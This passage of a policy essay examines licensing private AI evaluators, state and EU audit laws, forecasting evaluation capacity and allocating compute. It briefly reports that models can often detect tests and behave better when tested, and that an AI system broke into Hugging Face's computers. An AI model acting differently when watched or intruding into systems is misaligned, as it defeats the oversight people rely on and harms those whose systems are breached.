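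They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible. METR's access at Anthropic is generous but would fall short of AAL-3, because Anthropic withholds its models' architecture.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, and computing power alone could use up the budget for a small audit. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A licence that barred such gifts would make evaluators more independent, but someone would have to pay for the credits.

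Brundage and colleagues propose that a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" oversee AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would write standards for the government to approve, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials. It could pay more than the civil service does. To make it harder to capture, its board would have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might appoint members.

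A company that passes an audit would gain the trust of customers, investors and insurers, and perhaps access to government contracts, but no immunity from lawsuits. Its certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level after a major change, such as a new version of the model. If the company withheld something from the auditors without a good reason, they would draw an unfavourable conclusion about it.

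| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | A government agency | A public commission | A nonprofit with government backing |
| What the licence requires | Proof that the methods achieve the government's outcome | Technical competence and independence | Expertise, independence and adherence to audit standards |
| What the company does | Must buy oversight | May seek certification | Undergoes audits, under market pressure at first |
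| What the company gains | Permission to operate | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse | Trust, and perhaps insurance and contracts |
| If an evaluator is lax | Loses its licence | Loses its licence, and its clients lose protection | Faces public criticism, fines or loss of accreditation |

### Whether competition improves oversight

Competition for clients can reward lenient evaluators, as the history of credit ratings suggests. Hadfield and Clark recognise this, and in their design the licence sets the quality of oversight, while private regulators compete only on how cheaply and conveniently they deliver it.

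One evaluator might find 80% of a model's dangerous abilities and charge $2 million, while another finds 60% and charges $500,000. If a licence requires only 50%, developers will hire the cheaper firm, and the better one will go out of business or imitate it. If the licence requires 80%, the cheaper firm has to improve, and somebody may invent a way to find 80% for $1 million. Competition can lower the quality of evaluations or lead to useful innovation, depending on where the government sets the minimum and whether it can tell which firms meet it.

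Some industries make it easier than others to tell which private regulators meet the government's standard. Hadfield and Clark give the example of self-driving cars, where a government could compare accident rates among the clients of different regulators. Accidents are common enough for a lax regulator to stand out within months, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. If strict evaluation leaves a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and lax evaluation leaves 2%, the chance of getting through 20 years without one is 82% under strict evaluation and 67% under lax evaluation. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which kind the country had. A supervisor of frontier evaluators can't wait for outcomes, so it has to judge their methods.

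The small number of developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators, and five are not many more. If three evaluators share five clients, at least one evaluator depends on a single client for all its frontier work, and the others are unlikely to have more than two each. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's income may count as a threat to its independence. An evaluator with all five developers as equal clients would have no competitors, and would still need to earn a quarter of its income elsewhere to reduce each developer's share to 15%. Evaluators could diversify by testing smaller companies' products, but this would take their scarce experts away from frontier work.

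In theory, Ball's collective penalty deters developers from choosing lenient certifiers. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost the developer $100 million. The developer would lose money on average by choosing that certifier if the certifier had more than a 10% chance of losing its licence that year. But the penalty also falls on careful clients, which gives the commission a reason not to use it. If one certifier has certified three of the five American frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Developers might then find it safer to share a lenient certifier than to avoid it. A cap on market share would help, as would a short grace period in which innocent clients could pass an audit by another certifier.

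Public review, the safeguard that Brundage and colleagues stress, doesn't require such a drastic step. An oversight body could publish what each auditor examined, how confident it was and whether another auditor would have reached the same conclusion. The public could then see when a developer moved to a more lenient auditor. But this would deter only developers whose customers or investors care, and the public version of a report may leave out the evidence readers need to judge it.

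### What a supervisor needs

Licensing private evaluators could make oversight easier by reducing the number of organisations a government has to watch. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might have to watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This is a strong argument for licensing evaluators of hiring software, which thousands of firms use. It fails for frontier models, because there are about as many developers as there would be evaluators.

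It could still save work on the tests themselves by repeating only some of them and trusting the results of the rest. Suppose the five developers each undergo two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each. Repeating a fifth of the audits, the rate in the Gujarat experiment, would cost about $2 million a year. But that is only two repeats a year, so an evaluator that does two audits a year could expect to have one repeated every two and a half years. Repeating all ten would deter carelessness much better but cost about $10 million, as much as Congress gives CAISSI in a year.

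Checking evaluators by planting known faults in a model, as described earlier, has a similar problem with small numbers. If one evaluator finds 60% of such faults and a better one finds 80%, and each must find seven out of ten to pass, the weaker evaluator passes 38% of the time and the better one fails 12% of the time. With 50 faults and a pass mark of 36, both errors fall to about 5 or 6%. These figures assume that finding one fault doesn't help in finding the others. A supervisor therefore needs dozens of realistic faults, and has to replace them before evaluators learn to recognise them.

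Reading an evaluator's working papers costs less than rerunning its tests. The papers record which tests the evaluator ran, how many attempts the model got, what the evaluator left out and why it reached its conclusion. An inspector can use them to catch an evaluator that gave a model one attempt per task when twenty were needed. Brundage and colleagues want records complete enough for another auditor to reproduce the main steps. They also suggest registering the questions and the criteria for success before the test, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to suit the result.

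All of these checks need some skilled staff. Somebody has to design the planted faults and decide whether two different scores reflect negligence or an honest choice of method. Hadfield and Clark concede that licensing reduces but doesn't eliminate the government's need for technical experts. As warnings, they cite two cases in which private bodies did the checking with little oversight. Before 2008, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and the agency's oversight was badly underfunded. The Boeing case is the less direct comparison, because a licensed evaluator wouldn't work for the developer.

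Licensing private evaluators makes up for only some of the weaknesses that can keep a government from doing evaluations itself. A government that has 20 good evaluators and needs 200 can use the 20 to inspect private firms, but one that has none can't tell a good firm from a bad one. Hadfield and Clark hope that competitors would expose each other's cheating, but a competitor without access to the model would have little evidence of it.

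If the government has the experts but lacks the will to confront a large company, licensing may make matters worse, since officials can blame the evaluator. If the problem is political interference, as it was at CAISSI in 2026, licensing gives politicians another way to interfere, because an administration that can revoke a licence for lax work may also find a pretext to revoke one after an unwelcome report. Ball would limit the commission to technical questions and deny it broad power to make rules. A right of appeal and licences from more than one government would add some protection.

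### California and other states

California has gone furthest in creating licensed evaluators, which American laws usually call independent verification organisations. An early version of its bill SB 813 resembled Ball's scheme. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators later dropped both provisions.

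Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating evaluators and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an evaluator's integrity, objectivity or competence. The last ground is broad enough to cover subtle misconduct, but also a political dispute.

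The law doesn't require any developer to hire an evaluator. A developer that hires one may choose and pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case. The reward for taking part is much smaller than Ball proposed, so few developers may do so. Supervision is also limited. Evaluators report to the agency each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they may redact trade secrets and security information. They must keep the unredacted material for five years, but SB 813 gives the agency no express right to read it.

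A companion law, AB 1405, covers everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), these auditors must register with the state from 2029. They must keep reports and supporting documents for ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. People may not work on an audit if they had major responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The agency can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the register.

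OpenAI supported both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and a separate Californian system could add to the confusion. Hadfield and Clark's cross-border licences are meant to prevent such confusion, but they work only if states accept the same evaluators.

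In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom brought forward the deadline for the designation criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and told the agency to complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). He also asked for advice on stronger laws. The resulting report, dated 16 November, had four outside advisers, including Hadfield.

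The report would turn California's voluntary scheme into something close to a regulatory market. The state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed evaluators would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, which would fix a serious weakness in SB 813. The state could revoke the licences of evaluators that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning evaluators to companies itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If it did, evaluators would have much less reason to compete on price.

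The report has no legal force, and California's legislators can introduce bills based on it only when they return on 7 December.

Illinois required audits without waiting for a licensing system to develop, whereas California will have standards for evaluators that no developer has to use. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July, was the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each developer selects its own auditor, which checks whether the developer complies with the act. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement takes effect later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

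Other states have done less. A Virginia law signed in April only directs a legislative commission to study how independent verification might work. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the idea and has had Ball as a fellow, called Virginia the first state to advance it through legislation. Connecticut's legislature then passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. The federal FRONTIER Act, discussed earlier, would also license private assessors.

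### The European Union

The EU combines outside evaluators with a public body that can run its own tests. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks they find. The Act doesn't specify in detail how to do this, but developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

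Under the code, a developer should use qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff. It can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The developer chooses the evaluators, and no public authority licenses them. The exception for a failed search is sensible while experts are scarce, but it also gives developers an incentive to search less thoroughly.

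The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees this arrangement. It can demand documents from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

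The AI Office can therefore repeat a private evaluator's test, which would work like a back-check in Gujarat. Any penalty would fall on the developer, however, because the Office has no licence to take away from a careless evaluator. That may be enough if developers expect repeats, because the risk of a fine gives them a reason to avoid evaluators whose results a second test wouldn't confirm. But the Act doesn't require the AI Office to repeat any fixed share of evaluations.

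## Forecasting the demand for evaluations and adjusting capacity

The AI Office can repeat a private evaluator's test only if it has staff free when the model arrives, but it has to recruit them before it knows how many models are coming. Every evaluator has this problem. How well an evaluator copes depends on the accuracy of its forecast, what it loses by having too much or too little capacity, and its *adjustment lag*, which is the time between learning that demand has changed and having the capacity to meet it.

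The capacity-planning argument for private provision is that private bodies cope better with a wrong forecast, even if they don't forecast better. A firm that turns work away loses income, so it has a reason to keep enough staff. An agency gets little credit for spare capacity that proves useful and a lot of blame for idle staff. A firm can also hire and dismiss people faster, so it should correct a mistake sooner.

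### How much capacity to order

The standard way to analyse the costs is the newsvendor model, named after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short and Co the cost of having one unit idle. An extra unit of capacity saves Cu if demand turns out to exceed existing capacity, and wastes Co if it doesn't. It is worth adding as long as

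Cu × chance that demand exceeds capacity > Co × chance that it doesn't.

Each added unit makes a shortage less likely, so the two sides eventually become equal. At that point

chance that capacity meets demand = Cu / (Cu + Co).

Suppose demand for tests next year follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. If being one test short costs three times as much as having capacity for one test sit idle, the evaluator should aim for a 75% chance of meeting demand. This requires capacity 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about 120 tests. If idle capacity is instead three times as costly as a shortage, the evaluator should aim for a 25% chance, which requires capacity for about 80 tests.

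| | Shortage costs 3, idleness 1 | Shortage costs 1, idleness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting demand | 75% | 25% |
| Capacity | 120 | 80 |
| Average unmet demand | 4.5 | 25 |
| Average idle capacity | 25 | 4.5 |

Both evaluators know the exact odds of each level of demand, but an agency whose critics punish waste three times as heavily as shortage will still choose a capacity of 80. If a shortage is three times as costly to the public as idleness, the average cost is 79 with a capacity of 80 and 38 with a capacity of 120. Forecasts with less uncertainty would reduce the damage. With a standard deviation of 10, the two capacities would be 93 and 107 instead of 80 and 120.

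But a private firm won't necessarily choose the larger number, because it compares its own profit with its own wage bill. If a test earns a profit of 1 and an idle team costs 3, the firm will also build 80, no matter how much harm an untested model could do.

The law can affect whether evaluation firms keep spare staff. If a developer needs an approved test before it can release a model, each week of waiting costs it sales, so it will pay a lot for a quick test, which makes spare staff profitable. If testing is voluntary, the developer can release the model untested and a shortage of evaluators costs it no sales. The capacity argument for private provision is therefore strongest under a rule like the MONITOR Act's. Even then, firms would be paid for being available rather than for being thorough.

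### How long a mistake lasts

In a second illustration, demand doubles every 12 months, but planners believe it doubles every 18, and they order enough capacity to meet the demand they expect when it is ready. With a 36-month lag between ordering and delivery, demand grows eightfold while capacity grows fourfold, so the planners have half of what they need. With a 6-month lag, demand grows by a factor of 1.41 and capacity by 1.26, so they have about 89%. In general, the share of needed capacity they have is 2^(−lag/36), with the lag in months.

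The same planners would do as much damage by overestimating growth. If they assumed demand would double every 12 months and it doubled every 18, a 36-month lag would give them twice the capacity they needed, while a 6-month lag would give them about 12% too much.

Being able to adjust capacity quickly matters little when demand is steady. Stein and colleagues think inflexible staffing is acceptable in nuclear cybersecurity, where a regulator has few operators to inspect. They suggest that a less efficient public body might likewise be able to do much of the AI testing, because there are few frontier developers. Whether they are right depends on how many models need testing and how much work each one takes.

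### How many models to expect

Some laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide whether it needs extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would cross this threshold and two others.

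| Threshold | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | Not given | 14–16 a year | 6–35 a year |

Kumar and Manning get these figures by projecting the total computing power used for AI, assuming that 30–40% of it goes into training models for release, and dividing that share among large and small models in the pattern of 2017–2023. They assume the total grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a choice they acknowledge is subjective. Their data include only notable models, which probably makes the counts too low. The number of models that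 a law covers could also be higher if it applies to companies that modify someone else's model, or lower if some developers stay out of its territory.

They warn that a government that underestimates the count may build too little capacity. But political decisions can also reduce demand quickly. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from a Biden administration rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, a few weeks after the forecast appeared. An agency that had already hired people to apply the rule would have had to reassign them.

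Governments have an unusual advantage in forecasting demand because they write the rule that creates it. The number of new models above a fixed threshold rises every year, but the number above a threshold set relative to the largest training runs stays at around 15, which a public body with a stable budget could plan for. However, a relative threshold rises as those runs grow, so it can exclude models that could still help somebody make a virus.

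Fifteen models a year can still be hard to staff for. If they arrived at random, no model would arrive in 29% of months, and three or more would arrive in 13%. Outsiders mostly don't know developers' release plans, so a public body with a legal right to see release schedules could forecast better than a private evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill.

### How much work each model takes

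Stein and colleagues asked experts in 2024 how many people it would take to test one advanced model. Eleven replied, from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits. The resulting estimates for the following one to three years, on the assumption that the risks were serious, include these:

| Task | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 1–3 | 1 week |
| Experts trying to draw out dangerous knowledge | 10–100 | 1 month |
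| Tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies with deep access | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Studies of how people use the model | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Studies of its wider effects on society | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Judging the results | 3–20 | 1 month |

The four largest tasks together take 40 to 400 person-months per model. To evaluate 15 models a year, an evaluator would need 50 to 500 full-time staff. The tenfold uncertainty about effort is larger than the uncertainty about the number of models.

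A separate estimate by Stein and colleagues scales the staff numbers of existing American regulators to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in annual revenue. Aviation implies 600–900 staff for AI, medical devices 100–200, and company accounts fewer than 30. Nuclear cybersecurity implies 1,250–2,000, but that figure comes from 36 staff and a series of guesses about how much the industry spends on cybersecurity. Their recommendation of hundreds of public staff draws on these figures, which they describe as rough. Revenue is a doubtful basis for the estimate, because the same five developers could double their sales without having twice as many models to test.

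Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, described earlier, took four researchers 11 weeks. That is about ten months of one person's work for one question at one developer.

The capacity an evaluator needs also depends on how long the developer grants access. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. To finish ten person-months of work in that time, an evaluator would need about 21 people at once, assuming they could divide the work that finely. Developers can therefore make a modest amount of work unmanageable by granting access late. A law that guaranteed longer access would reduce the capacity every evaluator needs.

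### Tests that stop working

An evaluator also has to replace its tests as models improve, and this work may be growing faster than the number of models. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes, so it has to find people to do the tasks. It also needs tasks that are too long for the best models, because if a model completed every task, METR couldn't tell how long its time horizon was.

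Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, but according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, the best models had already nearly exhausted it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

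Longer tasks cost more to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so the equivalent tasks would then take 320 hours each and the same exercise would cost roughly $10 million.

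Money can't remove all of the delay. A person working full time needs eight weeks to finish a 320-hour task, during which the time horizon grows by more than 40%. This part of the delay affects public and private evaluators equally.

Planners have already underestimated this growth once. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. After a year, an evaluator that prepared for threefold growth and got tenfold would have tasks only 30% as long as it needed. If it could revise its plans every three months, its tasks would be 74% as long as needed. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but the November estimate is still about tenfold.

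The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), changing the set of tasks cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth from tenfold to seventeenfold. The time horizon of a single model can be even less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose estimated time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours because it had solved some of the hardest tasks available.

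For planning, the growth rate of AI time horizons is more dependable than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months of progress, which an evaluator can allow for by preparing its next tests four months early.

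Other methods have failed in ways that extra staff wouldn't fix. METR used to measure how much AI helped software developers by comparing their work with and without it. METR now considers that design unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. Models can also often detect tests and may behave better as a result. METR may try to build simulations realistic enough to prevent this but isn't sure it can. An evaluator planning for next year may therefore need a method that doesn't exist yet, and researchers can't promise to develop one by a certain date.

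### Hiring rules and the shortage of experts

If demand grows this quickly, hiring speed matters a lot, and on this point the case against public bodies looks strong. An American agency starts preparing its budget request about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, and once Congress provides the money, the agency may need several months to recruit people and obtain security clearances. A two-year lag would leave the planners in the earlier illustration with 63% of the capacity they needed.

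Pay rules add to the difficulty. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000. That is above the $150,000–182,000 that Stein and colleagues found for deep learning engineers in 2024, but frontier developers can offer their best researchers far more. Permanent civil servants are also hard to dismiss, so an idle one costs more than an idle contractor. The newsvendor rule therefore gives an agency a reason to hire fewer people.

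Public bodies can adjust fairly quickly. AISI replaced its outgrown hacking tests within months, and both it and CAISI have hired able people. The budget process delays them mainly when they need more money, so a multi-year budget with authority to hire during the year would remove much of that delay without making the evaluator private.

Private evaluators aren't large either. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* puts METR's staff at 30. METR would need all of them to place six people at each of the five leading American developers, as it has done at Anthropic. It was investing heavily in hiring in early 2026, but its growth also depends on the supply of qualified people.

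The best reply to the claim that private bodies adjust faster is that they all hire from the same limited pool of people. If 300 people can test frontier models well and one evaluator quickly hires 20 of them, 280 are left for everybody else. That evaluator has expanded quickly, but the country has no more capacity than before. Developers compete for the same people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and partly because existing researchers changed jobs within the company. An outside evaluator has no comparable reserve of researchers to reassign.

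In the longer run, higher pay should attract people from related fields, and private bodies can raise pay more easily than governments can. But a firm that trains a chemist to test AI models may lose the chemist to a developer a year later, which weakens its incentive to train anyone. A government can justify training people who leave, as long as they go on doing useful work elsewhere. The number of trained people limits both kinds of provider and takes longer to change than any other part of capacity.

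### Capacity for emergencies

Some demand has no paying customer. When an AI system breaks into another company's computers, as one did at Hugging Face in July, a government may want 20 investigators within a day. If such a team costs $6 million a year and investigates two incidents for three weeks each, it would be busy with emergencies for about 12% of the year. A testing firm couldn't charge anyone for the rest of the team's time, and a developer has little reason to pay in advance for an investigation that may embarrass it.

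Fire brigades have the same problem, and taxpayers usually pay for them to wait. A government could employ the investigators itself or pay a private firm a retainer to keep them available. Either way, the public pays for capacity that is often idle, and an agency afraid of being blamed for waste will avoid that. Such a team is likely to survive only if its budget is explicitly labelled as a reserve and protected from cuts in quiet years.

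Spare capacity in quiet months may not be entirely wasted, because evaluators always have new tests to write. If they spend those months on that work, the net cost of spare staff is lower, and the newsvendor rule gives a larger optimal team.

Stein and colleagues suggest keeping either some slack of this kind or a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, with contracts agreed in advance so officials can appoint them quickly. A pool is cheaper, but many of the best candidates will have worked for the developer under investigation or will hope to. It is also least reliable when several developers have trouble at once, because they will all want the same experts.

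### Automated testing

AI could shorten the lag for both kinds of evaluator by doing some of the testing. So far, there is better evidence that it can run tests than that it can invent them. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

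In METR's November study, models had to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. But the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. If models keep improving at that rate, automated design could become useful within a public body's planning period, and an agency that signs a five-year contract for human test writers now might not need them for the full term.

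Automation might not let evaluators catch up, because developers use the same tools to build models faster. It would also shift some spending from wages to computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. At the median rate, ten evaluators would use $6 million worth over 250 working days, more than half of what Congress gives CAISI each year.

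Developers could supply the computing power for free, as they already do for METR. The evaluator could then expand within days, without waiting for a budget or a recruitment round, but the developer being tested could end the arrangement just as quickly.

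## Allocating scarce compute by market, by plan and by public programme

When a developer gives an evaluator free computing power, it can't use those chips for something else. Evaluators, universities, startups and the developers' own researchers together want more chips than exist, so there has to be a way to decide who goes first. Priority can be set by price, by an official with a plan, or by a panel that reads applications.

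### What prices convey

Public choice theorists doubt planners' motives, but an older argument doubts that even well-meaning planners know enough. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, observed that allocating resources would be a matter of calculation if one mind knew every resource and every need, but nobody has all this knowledge. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as a machine that stands idle on certain days, and is scattered among the people who work there. They can't easily report it to planners, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality.

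Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who knows the local circumstances but little about the rest of the economy. Prices supply the information this person lacks. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

A researcher may know that a training run planned for Friday can wait until Sunday, or that it would work on older chips. A ministry that allocates a supercomputer won't know this unless it asks, and the researcher has no reason to volunteer it. If computing time is cheaper on Sunday, the researcher will move the run, which frees Friday's chips for a team with a deadline.

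Hayek's argument is narrower than its admirers sometimes suggest. He regarded everyone who allocates resources as planning, and the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for all. A company that allocates its chips from head office is therefore also a central planner, on a smaller scale. Hayek also accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, and he thought planning would be much easier if circumstances seldom changed. Prices also convey less information as they become more rigid. A customer whose cloud contract fixes the price of a chip for three years learns nothing from that price about this week's shortage.

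### Research that prices undervalue

Prices also reflect only what buyers will pay. Suppose an advertising company and a university team both want a cluster for a month. The company would earn an extra $2 million. The team would find a better way to detect hidden behaviour in AI models, worth a total of $10 million to the people who use them, but the university could collect only $100,000 of that. The company outbids the team, leaving society $8 million worse off than if the team had got the cluster.

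In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) argue for public computing programmes on the grounds that people who produce scientific knowledge capture too little of its value to afford large numbers of chips. Scientific knowledge is largely a *public good*, meaning that it is hard to stop anyone from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for others.

This is a good argument for public money, but it doesn't show that the government should own the chips. With a grant of a little over $2 million, the university team could have rented the cluster at the market price. Somebody would still have to recognise that the project was worth $10 million, without a price to go by. This is another form of Hayek's problem, since officials have to guess which research will help people who aren't paying for it.

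Ball opposed a central AI regulator but called for a public research cloud in a 2024 essay on Hyperdimensional. He argued that the leading companies publish too little of what they learn, and that renting chips costs far more in the long run than owning them. Whether owning is cheaper depends on how much the chips are used. If owning a chip costs $1.50 an hour, used or not, and renting one costs $2.50 for each hour of use, owning is cheaper only if the chip is in use more than 60% of the time.

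Another argument for public ownership is that it makes evaluators more independent. An evaluator who runs tests on a public cluster doesn't need computing power from the model's developer, although the developer still has to provide the model.

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, sorts public programmes into four types. A government can build general-purpose supercomputers, build machines specifically for AI, support a network of smaller centres, or give users vouchers for commercial services. Vouchers let a government pay for compute without providing it, but may subsidise the largest cloud companies. Public machines can also entrench dominant firms if the government buys the chips from them.

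### Google's internal market

Hayek's claim is hard to test on whole economies, but Google has come closer to testing it with its own chips. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal market that divides several hundred thousand AI chips among Google's teams, mostly for training models.

Google traditionally gave each business unit its own pool of chips. Administrators negotiated the shares every three or six months and left them more or less fixed in between. But a team might need many chips for a week before a conference and few afterwards. Supply changed too, because new chips arrived daily and Google sometimes took chips back to serve a surge of customers. Senior administrators knew the company's goals, but often only the engineers knew whether a particular job could wait or run in another data centre. The engineers didn't know how their job ranked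 against other units' jobs.

The market works in five steps:

1. Google's administrators give each business unit a *market weight*, which sets its total purchasing power.
2. The unit's own administrators give its teams a steady income of credits.
3. Engineers put their jobs in a queue, and software turns the team's credits into bids. Engineers can set a maximum price for a job.
4. About once a minute, the system finds the price for each type of chip at which demand matches supply.
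5. Each team gets the number of chips it wants or the number its bid will buy, whichever is smaller.

In symbols, a team that wants *d* chips and bids *b* credits at a price of *p* receives

min(*d*, *b*/*p*).

A unit can't enrich itself by issuing more credits. If it doubles the number while its market weight stays the same, each credit buys half as much.

Suppose two teams share 100 chips. Team A wants 80 and bids 60 credits an hour, while Team B wants 90 and bids 40. At a price of 1 credit per chip-hour, A can afford 60 chips and B can afford 40, which uses them all. Then A's largest job finishes, and A wants only 20 chips. At the old price, B could still afford only 40, and the other 40 would sit idle, so the price drops to 0.5 and B gets 80. A now spends only 10 credits an hour and can save the rest for a busier day.

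| Situation | A wants, bids | B wants, bids | Price | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams busy | 80, 60 | 90, 40 | 1.0 | 60 | 40 |
| A's largest job ends | 20, 60 | 90, 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| Both busy, B has half as many credits again | 80, 60 | 90, 60 | 1.2 | 50 | 50 |

Under fixed quotas of 60 and 40, B would have had no claim on A's 40 spare chips. Google does let teams use spare chips opportunistically, but without anyone deciding that those teams' jobs matter most. Sivan and colleagues liken this to assigning the chips at random.

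They compared a pool run by the market with a conventional pool. Both had hundreds of thousands of chips of the same popular type.

| Average share of chips | Market pool | Conventional pool |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 93% | 75% |
| In opportunistic use | 5.67% | 33.5% |
| In use for prioritised jobs (the difference) | about 87% | about 42% |

The market pool had about 24% higher total use and more than twice as much use for prioritised jobs. Its advantage therefore came mostly from knowing which jobs should run, and less from filling idle chips.

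The market also used chips that Google had been holding in reserve. Teams that serve customers keep spare chips for surges, and they can lend these to the market because they can get them back within minutes. Together with newly delivered chips that nobody had yet started to pay for, these loans added at least 25% to the market's capacity throughout a ten-week period. Faster adjustment reduced the harm from errors in demand forecasts without requiring the forecasts to be more accurate.

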